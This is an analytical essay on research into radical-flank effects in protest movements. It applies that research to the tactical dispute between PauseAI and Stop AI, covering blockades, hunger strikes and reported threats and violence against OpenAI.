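*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against net zero policies, but that its effect on support for the climate movement is "more ambiguous".

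### Mixed and null results

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) studied how moderate and radical groups each affect ratings of the other. Participants read a news article about two groups that were both nonviolent, both violent, or one of each. The researchers could then compare ratings of the same moderate group when its ally was peaceful and when it was violent, and do the same for the violent group.

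The first study described a dispute over sustainable catering at a British university, in which the radicals harassed people and injured a security guard. The second described a campaign against fracking in the United States, in which the radicals rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. Average support, on a seven-point scale, changed as follows:

| Study | Moderates: peaceful ally → violent ally | Radicals: violent ally → peaceful ally |
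|---|---|---|
| Britain, 485 people | 3.36 → 4.12 (d = 0.50) | 2.07 → 1.86 (not significant) |
| United States, 455 people | 3.56 → 3.83 (not significant) | 2.70 → 1.91 (d = 0.54) |

The moderates gained in Britain, whereas the American study found a loss for the radicals and no significant overall gain for the moderates. But the American moderates' gain (d = 0.16) was about the same as in the 2022 experiments, so the large British effect looks like the unusual result. The American study was too small to detect a d of 0.16 reliably. The moderates did gain significantly among Americans who sympathised with environmentalism, though the test for a difference between sympathisers and others was inconclusive.

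Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, planned to repeat the American study. He calculated that he would need 615 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the moderates' gain, about four times as many as Dasch and colleagues had. His budget allowed for about 500 people in total, which would give him slightly less than a 50% chance. By the end of October 2025 he had published only the plan and a pilot with ten responses, so the replication provides no evidence yet for or against the effect.

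The French experiment with 8,001 participants is the strongest evidence against a positive effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports no evidence that extreme protests increased support for a more moderate climate group. If the five conditions were of similar size, each had about 1,600 people, and a study that large should easily have detected an effect of 0.14. Joly and colleagues also found that the Berlin roadblock in their study made no difference to how Germans felt about Fridays for Future or climate activists in general, or to their likelihood of voting for any major party. This result counts equally against the contrast theory and the expectation that roadblocks discredit the whole movement.

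### When moderates gain

Contrast works only if people have a moderate group to compare with the radicals. The experiments clearly described one. Friends of the Earth was also already well known. Social Change Lab suspects that the effect works best in large movements where the factions are easy to tell apart. In a movement with no familiar moderate group, a person put off by a blockade may have no other group to support.

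The moderates' own statements about the radicals may matter even more. *They're going too far* reports a preregistered experiment on 1,407 Austrian adults in which a moderate climate group gained from the presence of radicals only when it actively distanced itself from them. It did not gain when it endorsed their actions. The moderates in the 2022 experiments gained without saying anything about the radicals, so public criticism may not always be necessary. But endorsement looks like a mistake for a group that wants to benefit from the contrast. Opponents, on the other hand, have an incentive to persuade the public that the two groups are one.

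A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, described by Climate Matters, found many cases in the literature where radical groups had a positive effect on moderate ones, though violence made a negative effect more likely. They concluded that moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the radicals, as long as the radicals' concerns seem understandable and their actions don't cross a moral line. Where that line falls may vary by country. Hendrik Meyer, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, suggests that blocking cars may offend people in Germany the way violence does elsewhere.

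Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Dasch and colleagues cite one study in which the Green Party won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and another in which a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. But they also cite research on the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, in which a mix of violent and nonviolent protest nearby predicted more support among conservatives for the protesters' policy goals. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns and found that an armed flank had no general effect on whether they succeeded.

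Moderates gained support in several of the experiments even though the radicals threw stones or injured someone. But the participants read a clear account in which one named group was violent and another was not. After a real riot, the public may not know who threw the stones, and governments that want to suppress a movement have sometimes labelled its peaceful members violent too.

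## How is the finding used in the dispute over AI protest?

PauseAI and Stop AI both want to halt the race to build more powerful AI, but they disagree about breaking the law. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a temporary pause on training the most powerful systems. The group holds lawful protests and lobbies politicians, as does PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Holly Elmore leads.

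Stop AI grew out of a quarrel over tactics. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore says in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), a *Fortune* article. They started Stop AI in 2024. It demands a permanent international ban on AI development.

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*. In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of four misdemeanours, though her lawyer said the judge dismissed one of the charges on free speech grounds. She was sentenced to 14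 days in jail and had to serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reported that she began her term on 14 August and is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

Three activists also went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices in September 2025. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days and demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

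The largest lawful protest by these groups was in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI's British branch organised it with several other groups, including Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harms of existing AI products. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300, and one marcher gave a similar estimate in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*.

Other movements have since joined the protests. On 10 August 2026, police arrested 13 students who had occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's Washington office. The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised that protest, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). On 20 October, activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded that summer by climate activists, civil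 rights leaders and trade unionists, organised the rallies. About two dozen people attended the rally outside OpenAI, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

### Objections to lawful protest

Some people who worry about AI think even PauseAI's protests do harm. They argue that the public now associates activists with blocked roads and damaged paintings. PauseAI does neither, but its slogans and placards resemble those of groups that do, so people may distrust AI safety by association. When campaigners argue about this online, someone tends to quote the abstract of the 2020 paper.

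The paper doesn't support the objection. Feinberg and colleagues compared extreme protests with moderate ones, and the moderate ones kept more support. In the one experiment with a control condition, the moderate protest hardly changed opinion of Donald Trump. If the results apply to AI, they favour PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking but give no reason to cancel a march.

The Berlin experiment described earlier supports the critics more, because some readers wrongly remembered that the protesters in the park had blocked a street. One group's reputation can apparently affect how people see another, though support for the protesters in the park was still high. AI protest also has much less of an established reputation than German climate activism, so there is less to carry over from one group to another.

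The writer and researcher Anton Leicht has a different objection. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, he fears that a popular movement would expose serious policy organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Only a small expert audience knows the arguments for AI safety in detail, so a movement's most visible actions would shape what everyone else thinks of it. Opponents could then blame policy organisations for the movement's mistakes, especially if both had the same funders.

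Leicht also worries about losing support that already exists. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because they believed the public's opposition was genuine. If AI safety funders had visibly built a movement beforehand, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the opposition as manufactured.

Leicht's argument doesn't depend on the activist's dilemma and would apply even to a movement that never used disruptive tactics. The 2020 experiments measured how ordinary people react to a protest, while Leicht is mostly concerned with how policymakers read the public mood. He reports that officials in the Trump administration already discount advice they can trace to major AI safety funders, which makes the worry credible, but he doesn't show that they would treat voters who phone their senators the same way.

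He also predicts that more popular grievances would take over a safety movement. The protests of 2026 give this some support. Protesters outside OpenAI in October carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and the marcher in London thought that about a third of the placards there were Pull the Plug's. However, neither event shows a safety movement being taken over, because Irreplaceable set out to represent many kinds of anger about AI, and PauseAI chose to march with groups that had other concerns.

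### The case for lawful protest

People in PauseAI have responded to the 2020 findings by pointing out that the research mostly concerns support for the movement, while they care more about recruitment and support for the cause. They also argue that Trump is a poor comparison because opinion of him is so polarised, whereas many people are mildly worried about AI.

The distinction is good, but it is a better reply to the 2017 working paper than to the version published in 2020. That version reported an indirect effect in most of its experiments, so PauseAI's defenders can't say that the effect on the cause appears only in the Trump study.

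Recruitment is harder to judge from the experiments' averages, because a small group doesn't need the average person to join. If a protest puts off 99 people slightly and persuades the hundredth to volunteer every weekend, average willingness to join may fall while the group grows. This could happen with a blockade or a march, so it doesn't favour PauseAI's tactics.

PauseAI says it stays within the law because many people won't join a group that encourages them to break it. Elmore says PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages so that nobody associates it with extreme views. She described an April 2026 demonstration on Capitol Hill, held alongside meetings with members of Congress, as "democratic change through democratic means".

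Organisers see other benefits that a survey of onlookers would not measure. They say that turning up in person shows more commitment than signing a petition, and that politicians sometimes ask lobbyists why nobody is protesting if the matter is so serious. They also say that some influential people may be privately worried about AI but reluctant to say so until the subject is in the news. These claims are reasonable, but they come mainly from the organisers' experience.

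Low turnout is a weakness. Elmore has said that PauseAI's protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The rain studies described earlier found that large peaceful gatherings can help a cause, but they provide little evidence about a protest of 300 people in London, and even less about one of two dozen in San Francisco.

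### The case for disruption

In October 2024, Stop AI set out a plan to barricade the entrance to OpenAI's office, return after each arrest and argue at trial that its members had acted out of necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The organisers hoped to obstruct OpenAI's work and to show people already worried about AI that they could act too. They thought that winning in court would allow them to continue blocking doors legally.

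The plan has not achieved its aims so far. Police cut the chains off OpenAI's door. The jury convicted Kaufmyn even though Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for the defence. She told Gazetteer SF that the verdict "made me disappointed in humans". But jurors can convict someone whose cause they share, so the verdict doesn't measure public support for hers.

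The blockades also haven't reliably brought publicity, which is supposed to make up for any loss of support. When Stop AI held a press conference on the day Kaufmyn's trial was due to begin, about 20 of its members came, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend. The group made national news in November 2025 when someone from Kaufmyn's defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena on stage, and again when its co-founder disappeared after allegedly threatening OpenAI's staff. A blockade that few people hear about can do little to help or harm the cause.

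Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, argues for sustained pressure on companies. He had attended a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that pressuring a company requires immediate attention, which you get "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". He also thinks the public already supports regulation, so the task is more to tell people they have a voice than to convince them.

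The 2020 paper is a poor guide to Trazzi's tactic, because a hunger strike outside an office arguably doesn't meet its definition of extreme protest. Passers-by may find Trazzi alarming or manipulative, but he doesn't stop anyone from getting to work. Critics who cite the paper against both the blockades and the hunger strikes are treating two quite different kinds of protest as the same.

### A fringe that others can disown

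Some campaigners who would never join a radical group still want one to exist. They argue that a government can safely ignore a polite movement if it will stay polite regardless. If a more radical group is competing for the same recruits, ignoring the moderates helps the radicals grow, so the government has a reason to compromise. On this view, moderates should publicly disown the radicals without wanting them to disappear. The usual example is Martin Luther King and Malcolm X.

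King is an awkward example because he used disruption himself, organising illegal sit-ins and street-blocking marches to force negotiations. Some people who make the argument would even welcome a destructive fringe, but Omar Wasow's study of the 1960s found that violent protests reduced the vote for the civil rights side.

The argument also works only if the opponent can make a deal. A company can offer a moderate group a new safety policy, but it can't pause the whole industry. OpenAI has made no known concession to PauseAI in response to Stop AI's blockades. A legislature could impose a pause, but blocking a company's door puts little direct pressure on legislators.

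Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, thinks a radical flank can help or harm its movement. It can raise an issue's salience so that "all boats rise", or the whole movement can feel "tarnished", particularly after violence. Her example of a success is Insulate Britain. Its roadblocks were unpopular, and the group said they had failed, but she says more moderate organisations then gained ground and won changes in policy. Britain already had established organisations that could use the attention.

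The public may struggle to tell the AI groups apart because PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, and neither group is as familiar as Friends of the Earth. Leicht thinks a positive flank effect is very unlikely for AI, because it requires a clear separation between radicals and moderates, and a movement that the AI safety field deliberately built would not have one. PauseAI US has tried to create that separation, saying in November 2025 that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding. The Austrian experiment described earlier suggests that such statements are worthwhile.

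People also disagree about who the radicals are. PauseAI looks moderate compared with a group that chains doors shut. A policy institute that asks for transparency rules may see PauseAI as the fringe, and Leicht takes roughly that view. A result that is good for PauseAI could therefore be bad for the institute.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Transformer reported that Stop AI had denounced his alleged actions and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing the following spring.

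On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. The suspect's known links to the protest groups are slight, though this is based on the groups' own accounts. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, none of them explicitly calling for violence. Stop AI said he had joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone told him it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

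Even so, some people blamed "AI doomers", according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence". She objects to the message rather than the tactics, so her criticism would also apply to a strictly lawful group that warns of human extinction, and to writers who have never protested.

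Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, drew the opposite conclusion, saying that the attack made nonviolent organising more important because such organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment, but that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. The case of one alleged attacker is too little evidence to tell whether these groups push more people towards violence than they draw away from it.

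The activist's dilemma barely applies here, because it describes a movement's choice between tactics, and by their own accounts neither group chose these acts. They can choose how clearly to distance themselves, though a loosely organised group may find that difficult. Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter the previous year. Yet Reichstadter spoke at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with the group.

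### How far the results carry over to AI

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to disruptive protest against AI companies. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of what AI campaigners could learn from the European protests against genetically modified crops, noted that there had been no significant research on whether AI protests work. Anyone who cites the activist's dilemma in this dispute is therefore extrapolating from research on protests for other causes.

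Most of the evidence comes from climate protest, and opinion on AI may be easier to change than opinion on climate. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, describe AI as not yet strongly polarising in advanced democracies. Disruption may be riskier for a cause on which opinion is still forming, but it could also be more useful because more people are open to persuasion. The climate experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

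Support for doing something about AI is broad but probably shallow. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Someone can say that without wanting development to stop, and agreeing with a pollster requires no commitment. The French climate experiment suggests that support for specific policies can fall after extreme protest. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, believes a pause is already popular and wants above all to avoid the kind of polarisation that climate policy has seen in America.

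The argument that disruptive protest draws attention to AI has weakened since the first AI protests in 2023. AI was then a fairly new political subject, and a small protest could help introduce it. By 2026, jobs, data centres and military contracts had made it familiar, and Fortune described anti-AI sentiment as extremely broad. A blockade now does less to draw attention to AI in general. It might still highlight the risk of human extinction, which is easily lost among the other complaints, but only if reporters explain why the activists are there.

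AI companies also differ from many targets of protest because they depend on a fairly small number of skilled employees. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that campaigning by people who work in AI had already changed corporate strategy. In 2018, after protests by its staff, Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon contract and then published principles against designing AI for weapons. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes this case in its survey of such disputes. Google's staff were asking it to give up one contract, while Stop AI is asking companies to give up their main business, which embarrassment alone is unlikely to achieve.

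Blocking the door puts these employees in the position of the stranded motorist. Some may already share the protesters' fears, and a chained entrance might prompt them to speak up or make them defensive. The participants in the experiments were members of the general public, so the results don't show which reaction is more likely. The choice of target made no difference to onlookers in the Australian and British studies described earlier, so the public may not forgive a blockade just because it is aimed at an AI company.

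The experiments also did not sample officials. A legislator may care less about the average voter's opinion of protesters than about whether any voters will change their vote over AI. Stop AI has begun to direct its protests at officials. Before her jail term, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group was demonstrating outside San Francisco's City Hall because the legislators inside are "the ones that need to stop those companies".
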